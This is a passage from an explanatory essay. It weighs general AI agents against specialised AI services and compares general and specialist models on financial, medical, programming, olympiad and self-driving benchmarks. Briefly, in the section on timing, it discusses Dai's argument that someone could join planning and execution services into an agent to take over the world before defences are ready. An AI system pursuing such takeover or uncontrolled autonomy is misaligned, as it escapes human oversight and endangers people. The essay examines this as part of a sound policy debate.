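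Gwern's second, more original argument is that an agent can choose what to learn from next, whereas a tool learns from whatever data its developers supply. Suppose engineers want to find the temperature, somewhere between 0 and 100 degrees, above which a seal fails. If they test at random temperatures, they need on the order of 100 tests to locate the threshold to within a degree. If they always test the middle of the remaining range, they need only seven, because each test halves the range and 100 divided by 2⁷ is less than 1. On simple problems like this one, the number of examples needed to cut the error to a fraction ε is proportional to 1/ε if the examples are random, but only to log(1/ε) if they are well chosen.

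The same principle applies to other choices, such as how long to work on a difficult input, which outside software to consult and how to design the next network. Gwern also cited AlphaGo, a Go program that DeepMind first trained to predict the moves of human players. At that stage it played at about professional level. It became superhuman only after playing against itself and exploring positions that never occurred in the human games.

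He added a short proof that the best agent can do everything the best tool can do, and sometimes more, because an agent can always choose to do nothing except report an answer. He admitted that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless and enough time to benefit from its experiments. He also admitted that agents can need much more computation and are harder to build. These are large concessions in practice, because a company has to choose among the systems it can afford, not the best possible ones.

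Choosing training data is also very different from acting freely in the world. An image classifier can usefully select more pictures of cats to train on, but it still only classifies images. Drexler's services could work the same way, with one service selecting data or designing networks for another. Language models have since complicated the debate, because they gain much of their ability as tools do, and developers then build agents on top of them.

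More importantly for this question, Gwern writes about agency and says little about breadth. A trading program, for example, acts without human approval but does nothing except trade. The essay is a strong reply to Karnofsky but a much weaker one to Drexler, who explicitly allowed services to be agents and so can accept most of it.

Ngo expected general AI systems to be agents with open-ended goals, because people are, and people are the only example of general intelligence so far. But evolution selected for reproduction, whereas AI developers select for programs that sell or impress other researchers. The comparison therefore depends on what buyers want. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says laboratories are trying to make AI more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. That is plausible,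 but a user may want only an agent that finishes one bounded job.

### How long the gap would last

Drexler's report describes a period when people have very capable services but nobody has yet built an AGI agent, which could give them time to prepare defences. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his early work on digital money, asked in the comments on Shah's summary why there would be such a period. Once the services existed, Dai argued, someone could connect a planning service to one that carries out plans, and connect both to the internet so that they could call on other services. Drexler's reasons why agents wouldn't arrive before services didn't show that agents would arrive much later.

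The two also disagreed about motives. Drexler thought AGI agents offered "no compelling value" beyond what services could provide. Dai replied that the value would be compelling to someone who hoped to take over the world before the defences were ready. Shah guessed that Drexler would say an agent couldn't do this, because it would be little more capable than the services around it. Dai asked why, in that case, the report discussed special defences against agents at such length, when ordinary policing and military defence ought to be enough.

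Shah offered a better reason to expect a delay. Existing methods trained systems to do well over short periods, and nobody knew how to train one to plan over years. If long-term planning was among the last abilities to arrive, many other services would come first. He also thought Drexler wouldn't count Dai's combination as an AGI agent, because it hadn't been trained as a whole to pursue a lasting goal. It would pursue whatever its user asked the planner for.

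As McCluskey read the report, senior decision-makers would provide a further safeguard by restricting access to the most powerful planning services. This works only if fairly responsible organisations develop those services well before anyone else has something equally powerful. McCluskey considered that plausible but called it "one of the weakest parts" of Drexler's analysis.

Dai has the stronger argument about timing. Drexler can preserve a long gap by reserving the name "AGI agent" for a system with one lasting goal and the ability to rewrite itself. But a general-purpose agent needs only to plan and act across many kinds of task, and a simple loop around a capable planner can do that. In 2020 it took only weeks for someone with access to OpenAI's language model to connect it to a computer's command line and try to make it work on its own. Connecting the parts is evidently easy, so any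 delay has to come from the difficulty of making a good enough planner.

There could be many such agents. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* gives Drexler credit for expecting millions of AIs instead of one huge system that acts as a unit. Millions of copies of a general-purpose agent, each working for a different customer, would fit that description just as well as millions of specialists would.

### Hanson's lumps

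Robin Hanson, who had argued against Yudkowsky's scenario of a sudden takeover by one AI, thought Drexler's critics were repeating an old mistake about companies. In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), he recalled that Marx and Engels predicted that a monopolist would dominate each industry and that the monopolists would then merge. He wrote that most scholars today don't expect this even of unregulated firms.

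Hanson calls something *lumpy* if it comes in a few large pieces instead of many small ones. Innovation is lumpy if progress depends on a few big advances, and tasks are lumpy if one system must do many of them together to be efficient. He had long argued that innovation is rarely lumpy, and he took Drexler to be making a similar argument about tasks. He understood the critics to believe that efficiency would bind tasks into large natural groups that nobody could profitably break up.

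Economists have studied a similar question about firms, called "make or buy". A firm does better to make something itself if the work needs close coordination with its main decisions, or if it is hard to write a useful contract with an outsider. Otherwise it usually does better to buy. A carmaker might design its own engines but buy its tyres, because it can specify a tyre in a page of measurements. The amount of work that belongs inside one firm therefore varies by industry. The same test would put Ngo's reading and writing in one AI system and leave number-plate reading to a separate program.

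Hanson also compared the critics to beginners in programming, who overestimate how easy it is to make large systems without much structure. He pointed out that even the best machine learning systems of the time had plenty of internal structure. But a single model can contain such structure, as the mixture-of-experts design shows. Companies often become harder to run as they grow, partly because managers have limited attention and employees have interests of their own. It isn't clear that a model faces the same difficulties when its developers add another field to its training data. Hanson's analogy with firms is most useful for raising the questions of how closely two tasks must coordinate and how easily someone can specify what passes between them.

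Hanson also makes a separate claim about innovation. Bergal (2019), who interviewed him, reports that he expected AI to advance in a slow, steady trickle and thought human-level AI was at least a century away. Yudkowsky had argued that the success of AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that learned without human games, was strong evidence against this view. In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, Hanson replied that one big advance should change the estimate very little, just as one big earthquake is little evidence of how often earthquakes happen. Two big advances in a row would be stronger evidence. Large language models could reasonably count as the second, though they improved over a series of versions from several laboratories and not in one jump.

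### What integration costs

A simple cost model can show how much depends on the connections between services. The figures are invented, and the model assumes that both approaches do every task equally well. A general model costs 100 units to build and 1 more for each task it takes on, so *n* tasks cost 100 + *n*. A specialist costs 5 units per task, so *n* specialists cost 5*n*. If the specialists never need to work together, the two approaches cost the same at 25 tasks:

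100 + 25 = 5 × 25 = 125

Now suppose every specialist must exchange work with every other, and each link costs 0.5. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of links grows roughly with the square of the number of tasks. The specialists cost 5*n* + 0.25*n*(*n* − 1) in total, and the general model is cheaper for 14 or more tasks. If each specialist connects only to a central hub, also at 0.5 a link, the specialists cost 5.5*n*, and the general model is cheaper for 23 or more tasks.

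| Tasks | General model | Specialists, no links | Specialists, one hub | Specialists, every pair linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110 | 50 | 55 | 72.5 |
| 14 | 114 | 70 | 77 | 115.5 |
| 23 | 123 | 115 | 126.5 | 241.5 |
| 40 | 140 | 200 | 220 | 590 |

Each specialist costs the same throughout, so the cost of integration alone moves the crossover from 25 tasks to 14. It therefore matters whether Drexler was right that links between subjects are sparse. If each specialist needs to work with only two others on average, there are *n* links in total, and the total cost is the same as with a hub.

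Ngo's objection implies that the hub can't be so cheap, since it has to understand every request and know what each service can do. Suppose the hub costs 60 units to build before any specialists are connected. The hub and specialists together then cost 60 + 5.5*n*, and the general model is cheaper with as few as 9 tasks. The estimate of 60 may be too high or too low, but it affects the result far more than the price of the individual links.

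Having more customers also favours the general model. If ten companies share the 100 units equally and each pays for its own tasks, each company's cost falls to 10 + *n*, and the general model costs less than unconnected specialists once a company has at least 3 tasks. Companies can share the cost of a specialist too, but only with others that need the same specialty.

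## Head-to-head tests of specialist and general models

The cost model treated specialists and general models as equally good at every task. Researchers have tested that assumption by giving both the same work. A fair test would take two copies of one model, specialise one, and give both the same amount of computation and equally careful instructions. Few tests come close to this. In most, the general model is also newer or larger, so it may do better for those reasons rather than because it is general.

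### Finance and medicine in 2023

The financial data company Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters, on a mixture of financial and general text. In *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, Li, Chan and colleagues (2023) compared its published scores with those of GPT-4, OpenAI's general model, on the same datasets. They also included small models that other researchers had each trained for a single dataset.

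Most of the scores in the table are F1 scores. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of a model's answers that are right and R is the share of the right answers that it finds. It is high only if P and R are both high. The last row gives the percentage of correct answers instead.

| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the mood of financial news and posts | 75.1 | 88.1 | 87.1 |
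| Labelling commodity headlines | 82.2 | 86.0 | 95.4 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 60.8 | 56.7 | 82.7 |
| Identifying relations in company filings | – | 46.9 | 56.3 |
| Answering a series of questions about company figures | 43.4 | 76.5 | 61.2 |

GPT-4 usually beat the financial model, and Li and colleagues thought its greater size might be the reason. The small models did best at marking exact pieces of text or applying fixed labels, while GPT-4 did best at questions that took several steps of arithmetic. The small models also depended heavily on training text that resembled the test. The one that found names scored 82.7 after training on similar agreements, but only 17.2 after training on general text.

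Later that year, Nori, Lee and colleagues tried to beat Med-PaLM 2, a model Google had fine-tuned for medicine, by changing only how they prompted GPT-4 (*Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, 2023). Their method, Medprompt, adds similar practice questions to the prompt, along with their answers and explanations written by GPT-4. GPT-4 then answers the question several times with the choices in a different order, and Medprompt uses the most common answer. On MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, this scored 90.2%, according to *From Medprompt to o1* (2024). That was 27% fewer errors than the best specialist model made.

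The Medprompt team set aside a fifth of each dataset until the end, and GPT-4 did slightly better on that part than on the rest, so they hadn't merely fitted their prompts to the test. But this doesn't show whether GPT-4 had seen the questions in training. Medprompt also drew its examples from medical practice questions, so GPT-4 used specialist data even though nobody retrained it.

### Programming contests

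*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) makes a more direct comparison. OpenAI started with o1, a general model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. It then turned o1 into a specialist, o1-ioi, for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics by training it further on hard programming problems and adding a hand-built strategy for choosing which solutions to submit.

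For each part of a problem, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 candidate programs. It also wrote test inputs, and the surrounding software grouped the candidates that gave the same outputs. A scoring formula then ranked the groups, and the system submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the same limit human contestants had. The later general model, o3, received each problem whole and wrote about 1,000 candidates. OpenAI submitted the 50 on which o3 spent the most computation.

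| System | Rating on the contest site Codeforces | Olympiad score out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1,673 | – |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1,807 | – |
| o1-ioi with its full strategy | 2,214 | 213 |
| o3 | 2,724 | 396 |

A gold medal took about 360 points. With 50 random submissions o1-ioi would have averaged 156, so the hand-built strategy for choosing submissions helped a good deal. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, o1-ioi scored 362, which shows that it had written enough good programs for a gold medal but couldn't pick them out. OpenAI found that o3 had learned to check its own work, without being programmed to, by writing a slow but simple program and comparing its outputs with those of the fast one.

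This result fits the argument of Sutton's essay, but it doesn't show that breadth made o3 better. OpenAI trained o3 with much more computation than o1, and the version used for the olympiad test had newer training data. Comparing o1 with o1-ioi is fairer because both have the same base. Specialisation added 541 rating points there, and o3 scored 510 points above o1-ioi. OpenAI didn't give o3 the same specialised treatment, which might have raised its score further. The experiment does show that a specialist can quickly lose its lead when its owner trains a stronger general model.

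### The mathematical olympiad

A similar change occurred at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains how AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, attempted the 2024 problems. AlphaProof had trained on about 80 million problems, and it writes proofs in Lean, a formal language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows. For hard problems, it generated variants and trained on those before trying again. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, and together with AlphaGeometry 2, a geometry specialist, it reached silver-medal level. People had to translate the problems into Lean first, and some solutions took days.

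In 2025 Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard with an advanced version of Gemini, its general language model. Gemini worked in ordinary language and solved five of the six problems within the contest's time limit. The medals can be compared only roughly because the two years had different problems. DeepMind had also prepared Gemini for the contest with extra training in mathematical reasoning, a collection of good solutions and some general hints.

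Specialists improved as well. *Aristotle* (2025) presents a system from the company Harmonic that also reached gold-medal level on the 2025 problems, with Lean proofs of five of them. The system combines informal reasoning, which suggests intermediate results, with a search for complete formal proofs. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) starts instead from a general language model, Nvidia's Nemotron, and trains it for olympiad mathematics. By this point the labels "specialist" and "general" describe a system's history better than its design. Formal proofs still have one clear advantage, because a computer can check them, whereas someone has to read a proof in ordinary language to find out whether it is right.

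### Medical models against their own bases

Many medical language models are fine-tuned versions of general models that anyone can download, so researchers can compare each one with its base. *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem not to be Superior to Generalist Models* (2024) did this with medical data that the models were unlikely to have seen. On one task, judging whether a statement follows from a clinical note, OpenBioLLM-70B scored 80.9% and its general counterpart 79.4%. But two smaller medical models did worse than their general counterparts, with OpenBioLLM-8B scoring 44.9% against 74.1% and BioMistral-7B 62.8% against 69.9%. Their medical training had evidently damaged abilities that the task needed.

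Prompts can easily distort such comparisons. Nori and colleagues mention a mathematics test on which one model's score varied by more than 10% with the wording of the prompt alone. If a team refines prompts for its own model and then gives the same prompts to a rival, the difference in scores may reflect that work on the prompts. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024) therefore chose the best prompt for each model separately. It compared nine medical models, two of which also handle images, with the general models they were built from. Hardly any of the medical models was consistently better.

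*BRIDGE* (2025) also found that most medical models trail general ones on clinical text, though a few newer, medium-sized ones did well. It attributes the gap partly to outdated base models and partly to training text that came mainly from journals instead of patient records. The makers of any specialist built on a general model have to repeat their work whenever a better general model appears, or fall behind.

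Specialisation did help some weaker base models. In *Large Language Models in the Clinic* (2024), medical versions of LLaMA-2, a general model from Meta, beat the original at every size on tests of clinical reasoning. A likely explanation is that newer general models already contain much of the knowledge that medical training used to add.

### Clinical products

Doctors mostly use finished products, such as UpToDate Expert AI and OpenEvidence, which answers clinical questions with references to medical literature. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), by a team based at NYU Langone Health, compared both with three general models. The test used 500 questions from MedQA and 500 prompts from HealthBench, which scores answers against points that doctors have agreed on. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, did the grading.

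*Nature Medicine* published an expanded version in June 2026, with newer general models and a panel of three AI graders. The expanded version's scores come from TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* and appear here beside those of the 2025 version.

| System | MedQA, 2025 | MedQA, 2026 | HealthBench, 2025 | HealthBench, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
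| GPT-5, then GPT-5.2 | 96.2 | 94.2 | 97.0 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, then 3.1 Pro | 94.6 | 97.4 | 90.5 | 79.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, then Opus 4.6 | 91.4 | 90.2 | 87.7 | 77.0 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 89.6 | 74.3 | 62.6 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 88.4 | 75.2 | 61.3 |

The clinical tools have identical MedQA scores in both versions. This suggests that the team tested new general models but reused the clinical tools' answers from 2025, which would put the tools at a disadvantage.

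OpenEvidence called for a retraction. Its two main complaints, according to Spichak's *Generalist Versus Specialist*, were that general models may have seen the test questions during training and that the researchers had asked OpenEvidence for access to its system to build a rival product. Eric Oermann, a senior member of the team, replied that the researchers stood by the study and had disclosed their interests properly. UpToDate objected to the small sample and said that others couldn't reproduce the study.

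Leaked test questions could put a general model ahead of a better specialist. If a general model would answer 80% of new questions correctly, but a fifth of the test was in its training data and it gets all of those right, it will score 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 100% = 84%. That beats a specialist that scores 83% without leaks. But OpenEvidence also uses a language model, so leaks may have helped both sides. After peer reviewers raised the problem, the team added 100 questions based on doctors' real queries, and twelve doctors rated the answers without knowing which system had written them. The general models again did better than the clinical tools, which did about as well as the AI summaries in Google's search results.

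*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) then found the opposite. In the study, 149 doctors compared pairs of answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 to questions in their own specialties. The main measure was a system's wins minus its losses, as a percentage of its comparisons. For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7, Claude −1.5, Gemini −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. OpenEvidence also led on usefulness, completeness, the quality of its sources and how easily a doctor could check the answer.

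The questions came from OpenEvidence users, who may ask it the kinds of questions it answers well. OpenEvidence also ran the survey and paid the doctors, although the researchers had no ties to the company. Only 1.2% of the 12,000 doctors it emailed completed the evaluation. Doctors tended to rate longer answers as more accurate, which put GPT-5.5's shorter answers at a disadvantage, but Claude's and Gemini's answers were about as long as OpenEvidence's. OpenEvidence still led among doctors without an OpenEvidence account, but by less.

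The two studies disagree even on HealthBench, where Feng and colleagues scored OpenEvidence +14.1 for accuracy, so the source of the questions can't fully explain the disagreement. The grading method may explain more, since one team scored each answer against a list and the other asked doctors which of two answers they preferred. When Feng and colleagues had AI models repeat the doctors' comparisons, GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. But the AI judges generally still ranked OpenEvidence first, so their bias alone doesn't explain the disagreement.

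A smaller test supports neither side clearly. *Battle of the Bots* put 126 questions about bone and joint infections to 15 AI tools, and OpenEvidence and Microsoft's general assistant Copilot came top. Even if OpenEvidence is better, this shows the strength of a specialised product, not necessarily of a specialist model. The company hasn't disclosed its base model, and Feng and colleagues attribute its lead to engineering and customisation for its users.

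### Where specialists lead

*Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (Zhang, Qi and Zhou, 2024) classed AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and the chess engine Stockfish as superhuman but narrow. It ranked the general assistants of the time at or a little above the level of an unskilled person. General models have since improved greatly, but mostly at work that people do with text, images and code.

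AlphaFold takes the sequence of amino acids in a protein and predicts the positions of its atoms in space, often to within about a tenth of a nanometre. In a 2020 contest, many of its predictions were about as accurate as laboratory measurements. The contest uses structures that laboratories haven't yet published, so entrants are unlikely to have seen the answers. A general language model can explain what a protein does, but a description in words can't replace thousands of precise coordinates, and its training text contains few of them.

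GraphCast, a 2023 weather forecasting model from Google DeepMind, uses the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, at about a million grid points, to predict the state six hours ahead. It then feeds its predictions back in to produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute. It beat the leading European physical simulation on about 90% of 1,380 measures. The European forecasting centre put its own learned model into regular use in February 2025. These results show that specialist AI can beat conventional software, but they don't compare it with general AI.

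Breadth can still help within a field of this kind. In 2025 Microsoft researchers published Aurora, which they trained on many kinds of weather and climate data and then fine-tuned to forecast air pollution, ocean waves and the tracks of tropical storms. Aurora is broad for a weather model, but it can't generate text.

Chess allows a direct comparison of specialist and general models. In August 2025 the Google-owned site Kaggle held a tournament for general language models, and even strong ones gave away pieces and sometimes proposed illegal moves. Stockfish, a specialist chess engine, examines millions of positions a second and plays far better than any human. The weakness of language models at chess isn't due to their basic design. In 2024 Google DeepMind trained a network of the same type solely on chess, using ten million games with Stockfish's evaluations of the positions. With enough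 examples of the right kind, it reached grandmaster strength at fast chess without searching ahead.

Time series forecasting predicts future values, such as electricity demand, from past ones. Several researchers had built forecasting systems around language models, hoping that the models' knowledge would transfer. In 2024 Mingtian Tan and colleagues took three of these systems and removed the language model or replaced it with a much simpler component. The forecasts were usually as good or better, so the language model had added computation but little else. This result doesn't rule out general forecasting models, some of which learn from a large collection of series in different fields. It also doesn't cover cases where text is useful, such as a news report that a factory will close next month.

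### Small models and equal cost

A specialist may also lead because it costs less to run. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) found that clinical models with 345 million parameters clearly beat much larger models that relied on prompts and examples, even when the small models were trained on few labelled records. In *Large Language Models in the Clinic*, GPT-4 scored 71.3 at finding disease names in text, while the best existing system scored 90.0.

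Newer general models may have closed these gaps in accuracy, but they still need far more computation. A language model does roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 200 times as much computation as one with 345 million. The small models won the clinical tests while using much less computation than the large ones, so giving both the same amount would probably have widened the small models' lead.

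A specialist model saves money only if its lower running costs cover the cost of preparing it. Suppose a hospital spends $10,000 on labelling records and training a small model. If the model saves one cent per document, the hospital breaks even after a million documents. A large hospital network might reach that in weeks, while a small clinic never would. Speed can also determine which model to use, for instance when software has to check every card payment before the customer leaves the till.

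### Transfer and tools

General models do best where many tasks share the same skills. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 outperformed its predecessor on almost every financial task, although OpenAI hadn't developed it for finance. Nori and colleagues used Medprompt successfully on exams in law, accounting and electrical engineering. Language and reasoning skills help in all these fields, but they help much less in predicting wind speeds.

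Software that operates a computer for its user needs to read instructions and cope with unfamiliar screens, so it gains a lot from general knowledge. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (Sager, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 87 papers on such agents and found a shift from specialised designs to ones built on general models. This matches Shah's prediction that developers would move from joining separate parts to building broader systems as resources grew. Researchers rarely abandon a method that still performs best, so the shift suggests that general models work better here, although a count of papers doesn't measure performance.

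A general model can also call a specialist as a tool. Language models play chess poorly by themselves, but one that sends each position to the chess engine Stockfish will play superbly. OpenAI trained o1 to write and run code, so its programming scores depend partly on the ordinary software that compiles and runs it. The general model needs to recognise when a tool would help and give the tool the right input. If it does so 95% of the time and the tool is right 99% of the time, the pair succeeds in about 94% of cases, and a perfect tool would raise that only to 95%.

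When a general model is combined with a specialist, researchers often report the score under the general model's name. That is reasonable for judging how useful the whole system is, but it would be misleading as evidence that specialists are unnecessary, because the system would fail without one.

### What a buyer would choose

Test scores leave out much of what a buyer cares about, such as price, privacy and how well a product fits into existing work. Joel Selanikio, a paediatrician who spoke to Spichak, prefers OpenEvidence partly because its layout suits doctors and it gives references.

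A buyer can also use more than one system. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a medical research and education centre, told Spichak that he looks up simple facts such as drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes difficult cases to a general model. A reader could not have predicted from a ranking of the two systems' average scores that he uses both.

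## How general the software that drives a car is

Driving shows which kind of system developers actually chose for a job after years of expensive work on public roads, whereas exams and contests can only suggest what they would choose. Driving is one bounded task, but doing it well requires some knowledge of almost anything that can appear on a street.

In his 2019 report, Drexler used self-driving cars to argue that a fleet learns faster than a single car, because N vehicles pool their experience and share the cost of training. He added that if engineers promptly correct the cause of each new error, the chance that any particular vehicle will encounter that error is at most 1/N. His example was Tesla, which was then building about 100,000 cars a year with self-driving hardware.

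Drexler also found it implausible that training a single system by deep reinforcement learning was the best way to develop both witty conversation and skilful driving, though he thought a general system might offer both. He preferred a system that drew on separate resources for vehicle dynamics, human behaviour and talking to passengers. He pointed out that a model trained only on roads might never learn that children chase balls, because this is rare on roads but common in playgrounds.

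### One decision, three designs

Suppose a ball rolls out from between two parked cars, in front of a car travelling at 30 mph. An experienced driver brakes before seeing anyone, because a child may be running after the ball.

In a *modular pipeline*, separate programs handle perception, prediction and planning. The perception program turns the sensor readings into a list of objects. If a ball rolls into the road, the program records it as something small with a position and a speed. The prediction program estimates where each object will go next, and the planner picks a path that avoids them all. A child who might be chasing the ball isn't on the list, so the planner may just steer around the ball unless an engineer has written a rule about balls. But if the car behaves badly, engineers can read the list and find out which program failed.

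An end-to-end network turns camera images directly into a path for the car. It will probably brake for a ball in the road if its training data included enough drivers who did, even if no engineer thought of the problem. But it doesn't produce a list of the objects it has detected, so engineers can't easily tell whether it detected the ball, or whether it would also brake for a runaway shopping trolley.

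Developers can also use a large model that never drives. This model, the *teacher*, may have learned from text and video that children chase balls, but it is too slow to run in a car. The developers run it on recorded scenes in a data centre and train a small model, the *student*, to give the same answers. This is called *distillation*, and in its usual form the training reduces

D = p₁ log(p₁/q₁) + p₂ log(p₂/q₂) + … + pₙ log(pₙ/qₙ)

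where pᵢ is the teacher's probability for action i and qᵢ is the student's. Suppose the teacher gives 80% to braking, 15% to slowing and moving left, and 5% to carrying on. A student that gives these actions 40%, 10% and 50% has a D of about 0.50, using natural logarithms. After training it might give 70%, 20% and 10%, which brings D down to about 0.03. A recording of a human driver would show only that the driver braked, so the student learns more from the teacher about each scene. On the road, only the student runs.

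### What developers build now

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, combines all three designs. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says the industry began with specialised modules, such as one for pedestrians and another for traffic lights, and calls the result "modular spaghetti" that nobody could maintain at scale. The company now prefers fewer, larger models, but it still rejects a single network that turns pixels into steering commands.

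Waymo had already explained the design in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). One component combines readings from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Another is a vision-language model, which takes in images and text. Waymo trained it using Google's general model Gemini and then fine-tuned it on driving. If a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane beside it is clear, this component can prompt the car to turn around or take another route. A decoder uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and propose a path.

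The components exchange vectors, and during training the error signals pass back through all of them. The components also produce readable lists of objects and road features. This design resembles the connected services that Drexler described to Shah. The lists partly address Shah's objection that such services become opaque, although the vectors may carry information that the lists leave out.

A separate program in the car then checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and can reject it. Waymo calls this layer "non-negotiable", but it is also based on AI, so it is not a mathematical guarantee. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, thinks competitors take a risk by relying on single end-to-end systems, because even the largest models hallucinate. Waymo has worked on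 self-driving for more than 15 years, so it would benefit if newer companies had no shortcut.

Tesla is the best known of those competitors. In early 2024 it released version 12 of its driver-assistance software, in which a network trained end to end replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code, by the company's count. Its cars rely on cameras and have no lidar. Wayve, a London company founded in 2017, has favoured end-to-end learning from the start and wants to supply one driving model to many carmakers.

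Mobileye, an Israeli supplier, keeps more of the old divisions in its software. It has developed one system for cameras and another for radar and lidar, each meant to interpret the car's surroundings without the other, and it checks driving decisions against written mathematical rules about safe distances. Baidu, which runs the Apollo Go robotaxi service in China, began with a modular pipeline whose code it published, and in 2024 it announced a large driving model.

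Waymo and Tesla have moved from software with many parts to software with fewer, the direction Shah predicted. But a system with fewer parts is not necessarily broader. Tesla's network does the work of several older programs, but it is still used only for driving.

### Driving with a language model

In *EMMA*, Hwang, Xu and colleagues (2024) at Waymo tested how much a general model could do if it handled the whole driving task. They fine-tuned the smallest version of Gemini to write the car's future path as text, in pairs of coordinates. The model received camera images, a command such as "turn left" and the car's recent positions, but no lidar data or detailed map. With a different prompt, the same model would list the objects around the car or describe the lanes ahead.

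One of their comparisons isolates the value of general training unusually well. They trained the same network twice on a public set of driving scenes, starting once from random settings and once from Gemini's. Its predicted path over the next three seconds differed from the human driver's by an average of 0.37 metres without Gemini's training and 0.32 metres with it. Further training on Waymo's own driving data reduced the error to 0.29 metres. But the test was easy. A simple network that relied on the car's own recent motion had an error of 0.35 metres, and Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that in many of the scenes the car has to do little more than continue on its previous path.

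On a harder test, which measured the error after five seconds, Waymo's best specialist model scored 0.63 metres and EMMA 0.68. Despite Gemini's general knowledge, EMMA took the lead only after extra training on 24 million driving scenarios, which reduced its error to 0.61, or 0.54 if it also described its reasons before giving a path. However, the specialist had better inputs, because it received object positions and road layouts prepared with lidar and human labels.

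The team also tested whether a model does better when it learns several driving tasks together. The table gives the percentage improvement over a model trained on a single task, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Tasks trained together | Planning a path | Detecting objects | Describing lanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection and lanes | – | +1.6 (±1.0) | +2.4 (±0.8) |
| Planning and detection | +1.4 (±2.8) | +5.6 (±1.1) | – |
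| Planning and lanes | −1.4 (±2.9) | – | +3.5 (±0.9) |
| All three | +1.4 (±2.8) | +5.5 (±1.1) | +2.4 (±0.8) |

Learning to plan a path clearly helped EMMA detect objects. Whether learning to detect objects helped it plan is uncertain, because the changes in planning performance are smaller than their standard deviations. Adding a third task brought no further benefit, and EMMA described lanes best when it trained only on lanes and planning. When Hwang and colleagues call EMMA a generalist, they mean within driving. Extensive fine-tuning has turned the general model it was built from into a specialist.

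EMMA showed some of the flexibility that Drexler wanted to get from separate components. It slowed for a squirrel, although nobody had trained it to detect squirrels. But it could process no more than four frames at a time, and its explanations were not guaranteed to match the path it planned. Even a version optimised for speed processed only three frames a second, so a car at 30 mph would travel about 4.5 metres between frames.

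Nvidia, which supplies chips and software to carmakers, tried to reduce the delay with *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). The system starts from Cosmos-Reason, a vision-language model that Nvidia trained on 3.7 million questions and answers to give it physical common sense. Alpamayo-R1 reasons briefly in words about what it sees and what the car should do, such as slowing because a cyclist is moving into the lane. A separate decoder then turns the result into a smooth path by choosing the car's acceleration and the curve of its route. Writing out each position as text, as EMMA does, would have been slower and might have produced paths that no car could follow.

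In road tests the whole process took 99 milliseconds, during which a car at 30 mph travels about 1.3 metres, which shows that a model of this kind can run in a car. On difficult cases, the model planned up to 12% more accurately than a version that produced only paths, and in simulation it left the road 35% less often. These results, all from Nvidia's own tests, suggest that reasoning helps, but they don't show how much the general training contributed. Waymo still considers vision-language models too slow and too poor at judging space to control a car by themselves, so it uses its own for advice while faster components react.

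### Why driving models can be small

A chatbot needs to store many facts, most of which a driver never uses. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) found signs of this difference in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, for which they trained 84 models at Waymo to predict how traffic would move. For the same amount of training computation, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model. They suggest that driving depends more on spatial reasoning than on stored knowledge. Another possible reason is that most driving data shows cars going straight, so a model needs many examples to learn less common manoeuvres.

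The driving models are otherwise very similar to language models. In *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, Vincent Vanhoucke of Waymo treats driving as a kind of conversation in which the words are small movements and a sentence is a path through traffic. Driving is thus another case of a general method producing a specialised system, as in Sutton's examples from chess and speech.

As Baniodeh and colleagues increased the computation C, the model's error followed

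L(C) = aCᵇ + L∞

where b is negative and L∞ is a floor that more computation doesn't remove. Suppose the error starts at 3, the floor is 2, and each tenfold increase in computation halves the part above the floor. The error then falls to 2.5, 2.25 and 2.125, while the bill grows a thousandfold. To use ten times as much computation well, they estimate, developers should make the model about 4.3 times larger and give it about 2.8 times as many examples.

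Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that the floor partly reflects their limited data and simplified descriptions of each scene, since the models were given no camera images. It may therefore not be a limit on driving itself. With richer inputs, the best model might also be larger. For now, the difference in size gives developers a practical reason not to use a whole chatbot to steer the car.

### What stays out of the car

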